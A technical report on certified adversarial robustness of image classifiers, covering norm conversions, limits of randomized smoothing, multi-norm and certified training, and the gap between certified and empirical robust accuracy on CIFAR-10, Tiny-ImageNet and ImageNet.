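The three channels usually have different deviations. The table uses typical values for CIFAR-10.

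| Channel | Standard deviation | Pixel change covered by entering 8/255 | Radius to enter for a pixel change of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.247 | 1.98/255 | 0.127 |
| Green | 0.243 | 1.94/255 | 0.129 |
| Blue | 0.262 | 2.10/255 | 0.120 |

VNN-LIB can express the correct box because each coordinate has its own limits. With an interface that accepts only one radius, the user must choose the largest of the three, 0.129, which covers slightly more than 8/255 in red and blue. Standardisation also changes the permitted range of a pixel. With a mean of 0.491, red values from 0 to 1 become about −1.99 to 2.06.

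In ℓ2, a standardised ball becomes an ellipsoid in pixel values when the channels have unequal standard deviations. A standardised ball of radius 0.5 extends 0.124 in the red channel, 0.122 in green and 0.131 in blue, so the largest ball of pixel changes inside it has a radius of 0.122. To cover a pixel ball of radius 0.5, the user would have to certify a standardised radius of 2.06.

The simplest remedy is to make the standardisation the first layer of the network, so that the radius applies to pixel values. All the verifiers in the table can handle this layer because it is linear. In a Lipschitz network, it multiplies the Lipschitz constant by 1/0.243, or 4.1, and the certified radius shrinks by the same factor. In randomized smoothing, the noise must be added to the pixel values before the standardisation.

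The error can be even larger for networks that take pixel values from 0 to 255. On that scale, 8/255 is about a thirtieth of the step between adjacent pixel values, so no other stored image lies within that ℓ∞ radius. The competition's traffic-sign problems use ℓ∞ radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, which make sense only on this scale. A radius of 15 corresponds to 0.059 on the scale from 0 to 1.

Published radii are easier to compare in steps of 1/255. Zhou and colleagues' MNIST radius of 0.3 is 76.5 steps, König's 0.012 is about 3, and Le and Cao's 0.007 is 1.8. If pixel values are stored in whole steps, a radius of 0.007 allows each pixel to change by at most one step.

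## What a certificate in one norm says about another

Even in the right units, a certified radius applies to only one norm. A user with an ℓ2 certificate may need a guarantee for an ℓ∞ limit such as 8/255. The certificate provides that guarantee only if the ℓ∞ ball of that radius fits inside the certified ℓ2 ball.

### Converting a radius

Let d be the number of input coordinates. A certificate of radius r in ℓp guarantees the same class for every change whose ℓq size is at most

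r·min(1, d^(1/q − 1/p)),

where 1/∞ counts as 0.

If q is smaller than p, the factor is 1. When a change δ has ‖δ‖q = 1, none of its entries exceeds 1 in absolute value, so |δᵢ|^p ≤ |δᵢ|^q for each entry. The p-th powers therefore add up to at most 1, and ‖δ‖p ≤ 1. By scaling, ‖δ‖p ≤ ‖δ‖q for every change, so the ℓq ball of radius r lies inside the ℓp ball of radius r.

If q is larger than p, the proof compares averages. The function t^(q/p) is convex, which gives

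((1/d)·Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p) ≤ ((1/d)·Σ|δᵢ|^q)^(1/q).

Multiplying both sides by d^(1/p) gives ‖δ‖p ≤ d^(1/p − 1/q)·‖δ‖q. A change of ℓq size r·d^(1/q − 1/p) therefore has ℓp size at most r, so the certificate covers it.

Two linear classifiers, each with its input at the origin and a true radius of r in ℓp, show that no larger factor is valid for every network. The first, for q below p, has margin r − x₁, which reaches zero only when x₁ rises to r, so its true radius is r in every norm. The second, for q above p, has margin r·d^(1 − 1/p) − (x₁ + … + x_d). By the rule for linear functions, its true radius in ℓq is r·d^(1/q − 1/p).

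Cullen and colleagues state the same expression in their Theorem 2, as the distance beyond which "potential adversarial attacks" exist. Their proof shows only that the certificate does not cover some points beyond that distance, and the network may still classify all of those points correctly. On the small network at (2, 0), a certified ℓ∞ radius of 1 converts to an ℓ2 radius of 1, but the true ℓ2 radius is 1.4. Some points between these two distances lie outside the certified square, and the network predicts A at all of them.

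### The numbers for images

Between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ the factor is 1/√d, so the loss grows with the size of the image.

| Dataset | d | √d | ℓ∞ radius guaranteed by ℓ2 radius 0.5 | ℓ2 radius needed for ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 28 | 4.6/255 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 2.3/255 | 1.74 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12,288 | 110.9 | 1.2/255 | 3.48 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 388 | 0.33/255 | 12.2 |

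On ImageNet, even an ℓ2 radius of 1 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.66/255, less than one step of a stored colour value. Limiting pixel values to [0, 1] doesn't enlarge this guarantee, because every value can still move by up to 0.5 in at least one direction. An image therefore always has neighbours that differ from it by the full ℓ∞ radius in every coordinate.

An ℓ∞ certificate guarantees the same radius in ℓ2, but that radius is small by ℓ2 standards. An ℓ∞ certificate of radius 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of 0.031, about a sixteenth of the usual 0.5. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ1 certificate of radius 12 guarantees a radius of 0.22 in ℓ2 and 1/255 in ℓ∞.

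Converting a certified radius from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ usually underestimates the true radius by less than converting from ℓ∞ to ℓ2. Take a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images whose weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution. Converting its ℓ2 radius to ℓ∞ gives about 80% of the true ℓ∞ radius, whereas converting its ℓ∞ radius to ℓ2 gives about 1/44 of the true ℓ2 radius. Trained networks are not linear and their weights are not random, but the example suggests that a small ℓ∞ radius converted from ℓ2 is often close to the true value, while a small ℓ2 radius converted from ℓ∞ may be far below it.

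### Certifying the wanted norm directly

A bound-propagation tool can avoid converting a radius from another norm by minimising its linear bound over the ball the user wants. On the small network, this certifies an ℓ2 radius of 1.341, whereas converting the ℓ∞ radius gives 0.958.

The gain can be much smaller on larger inputs. In the earlier example with 3,072 unstable ReLUs, direct linear bounds certify 1/28 of the true ℓ2 radius, and converting the ℓ∞ radius gives 1/55. *CTBENCH* (2024), a library and benchmark for certified training (training that optimises a provable bound), uses only ℓ∞ for a similar reason. An ℓ2 ball has no simple shape after it passes through a linear layer and a ReLU. *CTBENCH* cites an evaluation of ℓ2 certification on networks with 192 hidden neurons, whereas its own network has over 10 million parameters. This argument against ℓ2 applies to bound propagation,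 since Lipschitz networks certify ℓ2 radii at far larger sizes.

Luo and colleagues define Lipschitz constants that measure the input in one norm and the output in another, so a designer can work with the wanted norm from the start. But certifying directly in that norm doesn't always give a larger radius. On the small network, multiplying the layers' ℓ∞ constants certified an ℓ∞ radius of 0.778, while the ℓ2 certificate of 1.4 converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 1.4/√2 = 0.99, close to the true value of 1. Both certificates are valid, so the user can take the larger one.

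Smoothing can certify another norm directly with a different choice of noise, and this works well in ℓ1. Gaussian noise gives the same radius in ℓ1 as in ℓ2. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) showed that noise whose density is constant on cubes suits ℓ1 better. At an ℓ1 radius of 2, uniform noise certified 42% of ImageNet images and 43% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 26% and 16% for Laplace noise.

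### Why smoothing weakens in ℓ∞

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions might give natural guarantees for general ℓp balls. Three papers from 2020 found a barrier to such guarantees for every p above 2, including ℓ∞.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives the simplest argument. Consider a base classifier that adds up all d coordinates of the noisy input and returns A when the sum is below a threshold. If the noise is independent in each coordinate with standard deviation σ, the noise in the sum has standard deviation σ√d. A threshold that gives A a probability of 99% is therefore a small multiple of σ√d above the clean input's sum. An attacker who raises every coordinate by ε raises the sum by εd, so an ε that is a small multiple of σ/√d is enough to reach the threshold. Changing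 the shape of the noise hardly helps, because the distribution of a sum of many independent terms approaches a bell curve.

For symmetric, continuous noise that is independent and identically distributed across coordinates, Kumar and colleagues prove that the certifiable ℓp radius is at most

σ/(2√2·d^(1/2 − 1/p)) · (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B).

The next table applies this to σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, which gave an ℓ2 radius of 1.16.

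| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius from Gaussian noise | Limit for any noise of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.4/255 | 16.3/255 |
| ImageNet | 0.76/255 | 2.3/255 |

Better noise could at most triple the Gaussian radius here, which would still leave it below 8/255 on ImageNet. Uniform noise is better than Gaussian noise in ℓ1 but far worse in ℓ∞, where its radius on CIFAR-10 is at most 0.14/255 at the same σ.

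Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption that the noise coordinates are independent. They require one noise distribution to protect every base classifier up to an ℓ∞ radius ε whenever the top class leads by more than δ. The noise variance must then grow in proportion to d in 99% of the coordinates. They conclude that certifying in ℓ2 and dividing the radius by √d is almost the best that smoothing can do.

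Their theorem describes how the required noise grows better than it predicts the noise level itself. For an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and a gap of one half, it requires a noise level of at least 0.087 per coordinate on CIFAR-10, where Gaussian noise needs about 2.6. On ImageNet, the lower limit is 0.61, which is large for pixel values between 0 and 1. The barrier hardly matters at small radii. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.435 is enough to certify an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, and Blum and colleagues reported the best certified accuracy at that radius among the methods they compared.

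Yang and colleagues prove the most general result, since they let the noise distribution change from one input to the next. They show that certified ℓ∞ radii must shrink at least as fast as 1/√d, assuming that the certificate uses only the class probabilities under the noise and that smoothing leaves enough information to tell apart any two inputs at a distance of 1 or more. They call the second assumption very mild, but in ℓ∞ it covers two images that differ in a single colour value, which an image classifier rarely needs to tell apart.

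Large images contain a lot of repetition, and *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) recounts an argument by Cohen and colleagues that larger images can tolerate more noise. If σ can grow with √d, the ℓ2 radius grows at the same rate and the ℓ∞ radius stays constant. With 100,000 unanimous votes, certifying 8/255 on a 224 × 224 image requires σ of about 3.2, about three times the full range of a colour value. Averaging the noisy image over 7 × 7 blocks of pixels reduces the noise to 0.46, the level a CIFAR-10 image needs for this radius. But averaging also leaves the classifier only a 32 × 32 image, so the extra resolution brings no benefit.

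A certificate can also use more information about the base classifier. Yang and colleagues point to an algorithm that does this but takes 100 times as long as the usual ones. Their theorem concerns two classes, so they leave open whether methods designed for many classes could do better. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* names double sampling as another possible solution.

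*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) instead addresses a limit in ℓ2, starting from an earlier result that the certified radius is at most 5/√d times the radius of a ball containing a given share of the noise. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per coordinate, that ball has a radius of about σ√d, so the bound is about 5σ whatever d is. The bound therefore shrinks as d grows only if σ has to shrink too.

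### ℓ1 and ℓ∞ certificates together

If an attacker can choose between norms, the defender must certify a union of balls. The network is robust on the union exactly when it is robust on each ball, so separate certificates at the same input are enough. Two such certificates together also guarantee a larger radius in the norms between theirs than either does alone.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, calculated how much more. Let ε₁ and ε∞ be the certified radii, with neither ball containing the other. A point outside both balls has at least one coordinate that changes by ε∞ or more, and its changes add up to at least ε₁. The shortest such change in ℓ2 puts ε∞ on one coordinate and spreads the rest evenly, which gives a guaranteed radius of

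√(ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)²/(d − 1)).

On the small network, the ℓ∞ radius of 1 alone guarantees an ℓ2 radius of 1, and the ℓ1 radius of 1.75 alone guarantees 1.24. Together they guarantee 1.25. The gain is even smaller on a CIFAR-10 image, where ε₁ = 12 and ε∞ = 8/255 together guarantee an ℓ2 radius of 0.218, and the ℓ1 certificate alone guarantees 0.216.

A linear classifier gives much more. If its class is constant on both balls, it is also constant on their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them. Let a be the coefficients of the margin and m its value at the input. The two certificates mean that m ≥ ε₁‖a‖∞ and m ≥ ε∞‖a‖₁. Since ‖a‖₂² ≤ ‖a‖₁·‖a‖∞, the ℓ2 radius m/‖a‖₂ is at least

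√(ε₁·ε∞),

whatever the number of coordinates. For 12 and 8/255 this is 0.614, nearly three times the radius from the union. Croce and Hein give the exact value for every p, which is slightly larger when ε₁/ε∞ is not a whole number. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) puts the ℓ2 radius for the same pair at 0.6178, a little above what the exact formula gives. Either figure exceeds the usual 0.5.

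A ReLU network is linear only within regions where no ReLU changes state, so the distance to the edge of the region limits the stronger guarantee. At (2, 0), the second ReLU of the small network switches off at distance 2/3 in ℓ∞ and 1 in ℓ1. With these distances, the exact formula guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.894, less than the radius of 1 that follows directly from the ℓ∞ certificate of 1. Croce and Hein therefore train networks to push both the region edges and the decision boundaries away from the training images, in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ at once. They report the first networks with non-trivial provable robustness in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ on four datasets.

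### Training for several norms

In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) introduce CURE, a set of methods that train directly for the union. For each training image, these methods find an adversarial example in the ℓ∞ ball and another in the ℓ2 ball, then compute interval bounds on a small box around each. CURE-Max trains on whichever box gives the worse bound, and CURE-Random uses one norm for half of each batch and the other for the rest. CURE-Scratch adds a penalty when the bounds for the two norms differ on images that are already certified, and mixes in useful parts of ordinary training. CURE-Finetune briefly fine-tunes a network already trained for ℓ∞, using the same penalty.

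The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in percent. The last column counts images certified in all three norms.

| Training | Accuracy without perturbation | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 1.0 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 51.8 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| ℓ2 only | 78.6 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| CURE-Max | 51.5 | 33.9 | 19.5 | 21.6 | 16.8 |
| CURE-Random | 53.0 | 28.9 | 28.0 | 34.6 | 24.0 |
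| CURE-Scratch | 49.5 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 26.3 |
| CURE-Finetune | 40.2 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 29.3 |

The first two rows fit the conversion factors, since an ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.031, and an ℓ2 certificate at 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 2.3/255. However, the 6.0% is a lower bound. Jiang and colleagues used α,β-CROWN for the ℓ2 certificates, and some of the failures may be due to loose bounds.

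Certified accuracy in each norm does not determine union accuracy, the share of images certified in every norm. If two norms each have 50% certified accuracy, their union accuracy could be anywhere from 0%, if they share no certified images, to 50%, if they share all of them. CURE-Finetune has the best union accuracy because nearly every image it certifies in ℓ∞ is also certified in the other two norms, but its ordinary accuracy is 11.6 points lower than with ℓ∞-only training.

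Compared with ℓ∞-only training, CURE-Scratch raised union accuracy on MNIST from 38.5% to 70.5%, at radii of 0.3 in ℓ∞, 1 in ℓ2 and 2 in ℓ1. On Tiny-ImageNet, CURE-Random raised it from 12.9% to 23.5%, at radii of 1/255, 36/255 and 72/255 in the same norms. The abstract's figures of 32.0%, 25.8% and 10.6% for the three datasets are these gains in percentage points, although its wording suggests final values.

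A single ℓ2 certificate would also cover all three balls if its radius were large enough. For the Tiny-ImageNet radii, it would have to be 111/255. LipNeXt, the Lipschitz network, certifies 18.0% of Tiny-ImageNet images at 108/255, so conversion alone would give a union accuracy slightly below 18%. That is lower than CURE-Random's result but higher than the 12.9% from ℓ∞-only training, though the networks differ too much for a close comparison. For the CIFAR-10 radii, the ℓ2 radius would have to be 1.74, four times the largest in LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 results.

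## The gap between certified and empirical robustness

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a network's robustness, because a verifier may fail to prove robustness that exists. Empirical robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack, is an upper bound. Published values of the two can be more than 30 percentage points apart. Part of this gap is uncertainty about a single network's robustness, but most of it comes from comparing different networks.

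### Two limits on one network

Suppose a network classifies 780 of 1,000 test images correctly. At some norm and radius, an attack finds counterexamples for 160 of them, which leaves 620. A verifier proves local robustness for 540 of these and runs out of time on the other 80. The certified accuracy is 54% and the empirical robust accuracy is 62%. The true robust accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly throughout the ball, lies between them:

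certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

The first inequality holds because a sound verifier never proves a false property, and the second because an image with a counterexample is not robust. If a stronger attack breaks 25 of the 80 undecided images, the upper figure falls to 59.5%. If a better verifier proves 30 of the others robust, the lower figure rises to 57%. Both changes reflect better knowledge of the same network. A complete verifier with unlimited time would make the two figures equal.

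Maleki and colleagues combined two verifiers on an MNIST network whose robust accuracy had an upper limit of 48%. Using both verifiers instead of the semidefinite one alone reduced the uncertainty from 26 percentage points to 12. They call the proven share "empirical robust accuracy", whereas this report uses that term for the upper limit, so readers have to check which figure a paper means.

Certified accuracy is guaranteed not to exceed empirical robust accuracy only if both figures refer to the same network, images, norm and radius. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) lists a Tiny-ImageNet network with an empirical robust accuracy of 32.3% and a certified accuracy of 32.6%. The empirical figure covers 10,000 images, while the certified figure covers only the first 500. Over all 10,000, the certified accuracy is 27.9%.

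### How the standard attacks work

Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss J, the quantity that training minimises, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. *Towards*-style optimisation attacks aside, the usual ℓ∞ attack repeats one step, which *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) writes as

x′ ← clip(x′ + s·sign(∇J(x′))).

Every coordinate moves by the step size s in the direction that raises the loss, and "clip" moves any coordinate outside the ball back to the ball's edge. This procedure, usually started from a random point in the ball, is called projected gradient descent (PGD).

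An attack on the small network starts at (2, 0) with a radius of 1.1 and a step size of 0.15 times the radius, so each step lowers both coordinates by 0.165. After six steps, the margin is 0.07 and the network still predicts A. The seventh step reaches the corner (0.9, −1.1), where the margin is −0.7. An evaluation that stopped the attack after six steps would therefore count this input as robust.

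More steps do not always help, because the path can end at a point where every small move lowers the loss even though a counterexample exists elsewhere. Some defences also make the gradient useless without making the network robust. AutoAttack reduces these risks by combining four attacks and counting an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. FAB looks for the nearest point across the decision boundary. The Square Attack changes random square patches and uses only the network's scores, so it still works when the gradient is useless.

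RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by their accuracy under attack, lists each network's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the lowest accuracy from any known attack. For nearly all networks on its CIFAR-10 list, the two differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. The table shows three exceptions, all existing networks to which researchers added a component. Figures are percentages at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

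| Base network and added component | Base network, lowest known | With component, AutoAttack | With component, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| WideResNet-70-16 with a neural ODE block | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

MeanSparse and a neural ODE block each seemed to improve the base network's robustness under AutoAttack, but attacks adapted to each component reduced robust accuracy below that of the base network. The attack on MeanSparse replaced the component with a smoother substitute when computing gradients. The attack on the neural ODE block reused adversarial examples made for the base network.

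Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that an empirical figure depends on when it was measured and with which attacks. Better tools improve a certified figure, but no future attack within the ball can lower it if the proofs are correct.

### The best attacked and the best certified networks

RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list includes one network with a certified accuracy, from 2020. It classifies 44.73% of unaltered images correctly (its clean accuracy) and 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack, and it is provably robust on 32.24%. Its true robust accuracy is therefore known to within 0.4 points. The network at the top of the list has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and an empirical robust accuracy of 73.71%. The 41-point difference between 32.24% and 73.71% doesn't measure how much robustness a verifier has missed, because the figures belong to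 different networks.

The next table compares the strongest figures available with those of adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training replaces each training image with an adversarial example that an attack generates during training. AD-CERT comes from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026). CC-Dist and the adversarially trained networks are De Palma's. All radii are in ℓ∞, and all figures are percentages.

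| Dataset and radius | Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | adversarially trained | 88.2 | 73.3 | 1.2* |
| | AD-CERT | 79.2 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | top of RobustBench | 93.7 | 73.7 | – |
| | adversarially trained | 78.2 | 41.6 | 0.0* |
| | SortNet | 54.8 | – | 40.4 |
| | AD-CERT | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | adversarially trained | 47.2 | 34.2 | 17.4* |
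| | AD-CERT | 40.1 | 31.1 | 28.2 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | adversarially trained | 40.3 | 25.3 | 0.0* |
| | CC-Dist, mean of six runs | 28.6 | 18.4 | 14.1 |

\* First 500 test images only.

SortNet, a Lipschitz network built for ℓ∞, has the highest certified accuracy in this comparison at 8/255 but is well behind at the smaller radii, with 56.9% at 2/255 and 18.2% on Tiny-ImageNet. RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 networks in ℓ∞ only at 8/255, so the figures for accuracy under attack at 2/255 come from a much smaller network. The ImageNet rows use photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The ImageNet certificates from Lipschitz networks and smoothing described earlier are for ℓ2 balls, so comparing them with ℓ∞ attacks would not be valid.

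Empirical robust accuracy at 8/255 has risen much faster than certified accuracy. On RobustBench, an adversarially trained network published in 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.0%, and the 2024 leader has 73.7%. Certified accuracy for ReLU networks rose from 32.2% in 2020 to 35.8% in 2026.

### Size, data and loose bounds

Much of the gap at 8/255 disappears when the networks are alike. The adversarially trained network in the table has the same seven-layer architecture, CNN-7, as AD-CERT, and neither used extra images. Its empirical robust accuracy is 41.6%, 5.8 points above AD-CERT's certified accuracy, while the RobustBench leader is 37.9 points above. The gap between CNN-7 networks is 8.2 points at 2/255, 6.0 on Tiny-ImageNet and 11.2 on the reduced ImageNet.

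Network size and training data explain most of the remaining gap. The RobustBench leader is a far larger network and was trained on 300 million synthetic images, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Among three RobustBench networks trained with the same method and the same 100 million synthetic images, robust accuracy rises from 58.5% for the smallest to 66.1% for the largest. With another method, a large network reached 57.1% without extra images and 65.9% with them. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) likewise attributes recent progress to extra data on CIFAR-10 and to larger models on ImageNet.

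Certified training cannot use larger networks as freely, because the finished network must still be verified. De Palma used quick CROWN bounds for a larger network, PreActResNet-18, because the branch-and-bound tool did not support it. These bounds gave a certified accuracy of 53.6% at radius 2/255, but a complete verifier might have certified more.

Even when the networks are the same size, the comparison is between an upper limit on one network's robust accuracy and a lower limit on the other's. The adversarially trained network at 8/255 has no proofs for any of its first 500 images, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere between almost zero and 41.6%. This uncertainty comes from loose bounds and timeouts. Mangal and colleagues cite results from 2021 in which leading verifiers took up to five minutes per image and settled at most 80% of the cases on a small adversarially trained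 network.

The clean accuracies involve no such uncertainty. At 8/255, AD-CERT's accuracy on unaltered images is 24.5 percentage points lower than that of the adversarially trained network of the same design, because of how it was trained.

### Training on interval bounds

Certified training computes a lower bound on each margin over the ball and uses these bounds in the loss in place of the network's actual margins. The loss is low only if the bounds are well above zero, which proves the image robust. Training can therefore reduce the loss by making the network more robust or by making the bounds tighter, but tightening the bounds restricts which functions the network can compute.

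Interval bounds illustrate the restriction. On the small network at (2, 0), they gave a lower limit of 7 − 9ε on the margin, while the true minimum was 7 − 7ε. If the input of the second ReLU changes from x₁ − 2x₂ to 4 − x₁ − 2x₂, its value at (2, 0) is still 2, so the margin there is still 7. The interval bound remains 7 − 9ε. But the effects of x₁ through the two neurons now add up instead of partly cancelling, so the true minimum is also 7 − 9ε, and the true radius falls from 1 to 0.778.

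Interval training assigns both networks the same loss, although the original is more robust. The loss does not account for effects that cancel, so it penalises large weights even where cancellation makes them harmless. Accurate classifiers often depend on this cancellation. In the CTBENCH results at radius 2/255, pure interval training reaches 67.5% clean accuracy, compared with 88.2% for De Palma's adversarially trained network.

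Training with a tighter bound often produces worse networks than training with a looser one, even though the tighter bound would verify the original network's robustness. CROWN-IBP combines intervals with the tighter linear bounds of CROWN. The table gives CTBENCH's results, as clean accuracy / certified accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Intervals | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.5 / 56.0 | 67.6 / 54.0 |
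| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 48.3 / 32.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 26.8 / 19.8 | 28.4 / 22.1 |

Melis and colleagues write that tighter relaxations consistently do worse. This paradox is common, but the Tiny-ImageNet row is a counterexample.

Jovanović and co-workers found that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. For example, one common rule for linear bounds gives a ReLU's lower line a slope of 1 if the upper end of its input range is farther from zero than the lower end, and a slope of 0 otherwise. The lowest point of the line is −1 for a range of −1 to 1.01, but 0 for a range of −1 to 0.99. A tiny change in the weights can therefore move the bound by 1, and the gradient does not reflect this jump. The interval lower bound is 0 for both ranges.

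Mao and co-workers explain the result by noting that interval training produces networks on which intervals lose little precision as they pass through the layers, like the altered small network. Training on other relaxations does not have this effect. Interval bounds may therefore be fairly tight on a network trained with them, even though they are the loosest on an arbitrary network.

The explanations are compatible but suggest different remedies. If the main obstacle is a discontinuous loss, smoothing the loss should make tight relaxations useful. De Palma cites recent work that does this, and evidence that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more functions.

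### Mixing attacks and bounds

The loss at an adversarial example is at most the true worst-case loss, and the loss from interval bounds is at least that. Most of the strongest recent methods train on something in between. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average:

(1 − α)·(loss at the adversarial example) + α·(loss from intervals).

On the small network at a radius of 0.9, an attack finds a margin of 0.7, and interval bounds give −1.1. The usual loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), is 0.40 for the first margin and 1.39 for the second. MTL-IBP averages these two losses with weight α on the second, which gives 0.41 for α = 0.01 and 0.90 for α = 0.5. CC-IBP averages the margins before computing the loss, which gives 0.80 for α = 0.5.

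SABR computes intervals over a small box around the adversarial example, a technique that CURE later used for several norms. TAPS uses intervals in the first part of the network and an attack in the second. De Palma and co-workers call a loss "expressive" if one parameter can move it continuously from the attack loss to the bound loss.

A mixed loss is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove robustness. A separate verifier, usually using branch and bound, produces the certificates after training. This allows the network to be less regular than pure interval training requires. At 2/255 in CTBENCH, MTL-IBP raised certified accuracy from 56.0% to 64.4% and clean accuracy from 67.5% to 78.8%. At 8/255, it raised clean accuracy by 5.8 points but certified accuracy by only 0.1.

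The best α depends strongly on the radius. For CC-IBP on CIFAR-10, De Palma uses 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. The larger radius seems to need far more weight on the interval bounds, which helps explain the lower clean accuracy at 8/255. When Melis and colleagues lowered α in their own method on Tiny-ImageNet, clean and empirical robust accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply once the network became too hard to verify.

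### Learning from a robust teacher

Two methods from 2026 add distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). In both, the teacher is an adversarially trained CNN-7, which is accurate and resists attacks but is almost impossible to verify. The student has the same architecture.

De Palma's CC-Dist adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss for differences between the student's and the teacher's features, the values that enter the last linear layer. For each feature, it starts with an interval that contains every value the student's feature can take in the ball, then shrinks it towards the student's value at the adversarial example by the factor α from CC-IBP. The penalty is the squared distance from the teacher's value on the unaltered image to the farther end of the shrunken interval. Suppose the teacher's value is 2, the student's adversarial value is 1.8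 and the interval runs from 0 to 5. For α = 0.5, the shrunken interval runs from 0.9 to 3.4 and the penalty is 1.4² = 1.96. For α = 0.01, the interval shrinks almost to the single value 1.8 and the penalty is about 0.05.

The table compares the two methods over six training runs each, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Clean, CC-IBP | Clean, CC-Dist | Certified, CC-IBP | Certified, CC-Dist |
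|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83 ± 0.29 | 81.59 ± 0.15 | 63.51 ± 0.25 | 64.43 ± 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13 ± 0.32 | 55.18 ± 0.25 | 34.89 ± 0.39 | 35.05 ± 0.50 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31 ± 0.40 | 43.86 ± 0.21 | 26.45 ± 0.24 | 27.61 ± 0.21 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | 26.41 ± 0.95 | 28.62 ± 0.94 | 13.56 ± 0.15 | 14.12 ± 0.19 |

Distillation improves clean accuracy in every setting, and certified accuracy in every setting except 8/255. It also takes more computation. Training the teacher adds almost 70% to the training time on Tiny-ImageNet, and De Palma estimates that verifying the reduced ImageNet network would take 14 days, compared with 9 for CC-IBP. De Palma also tuned the settings on the same images used to measure the final accuracies. Earlier papers did this too, so the comparison between methods is still fair, but all the accuracies may be slightly higher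 than they would be on new images.

AD-CERT distills the outputs instead. It keeps the interval part of a mixture like MTL-IBP's but replaces the attack loss with a measure of how far the student's class probabilities on the adversarial example are from the teacher's on the unaltered image. If the teacher assigns 90% to "horse" and 5% to "deer", this measure is lowest when the student's margin between them is log(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9. Ordinary adversarial training has no such target, because a larger margin always lowers its loss. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother.

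The adversarial example is essential when the student learns only from the teacher's outputs. Melis and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 students to match the teacher on unaltered images alone, without any interval term. At 8/255, the student's clean accuracy was 81.3%, higher than the teacher's, but its empirical robust accuracy was only 0.5%, compared with 42.5% for the teacher.

AD-CERT's certified accuracies exceed the best earlier ones for ReLU networks by an average of 0.37 points over CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist with their own teacher and settings. At a radius of 2/255, they certified 59.8% of images for CC-Dist and 65.2% for AD-CERT, although CC-Dist did slightly better under AutoAttack (70.0% against 68.4%). De Palma's own runs of CC-Dist averaged 64.4% certified accuracy. Changing the teacher and settings therefore changed CC-Dist's certified accuracy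 by nearly five points, far more than AD-CERT's 0.37-point improvement. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the difference.

### Variation between training runs

The random seed sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training images. Le and Cao found that certified accuracy varied widely among their ten MNIST networks. They repeated the experiment with networks that detect frost in photographs of the surface of Mars. The standard deviation of certified accuracy across seeds was between 4.9 and 11.8 percentage points, depending on the radius.

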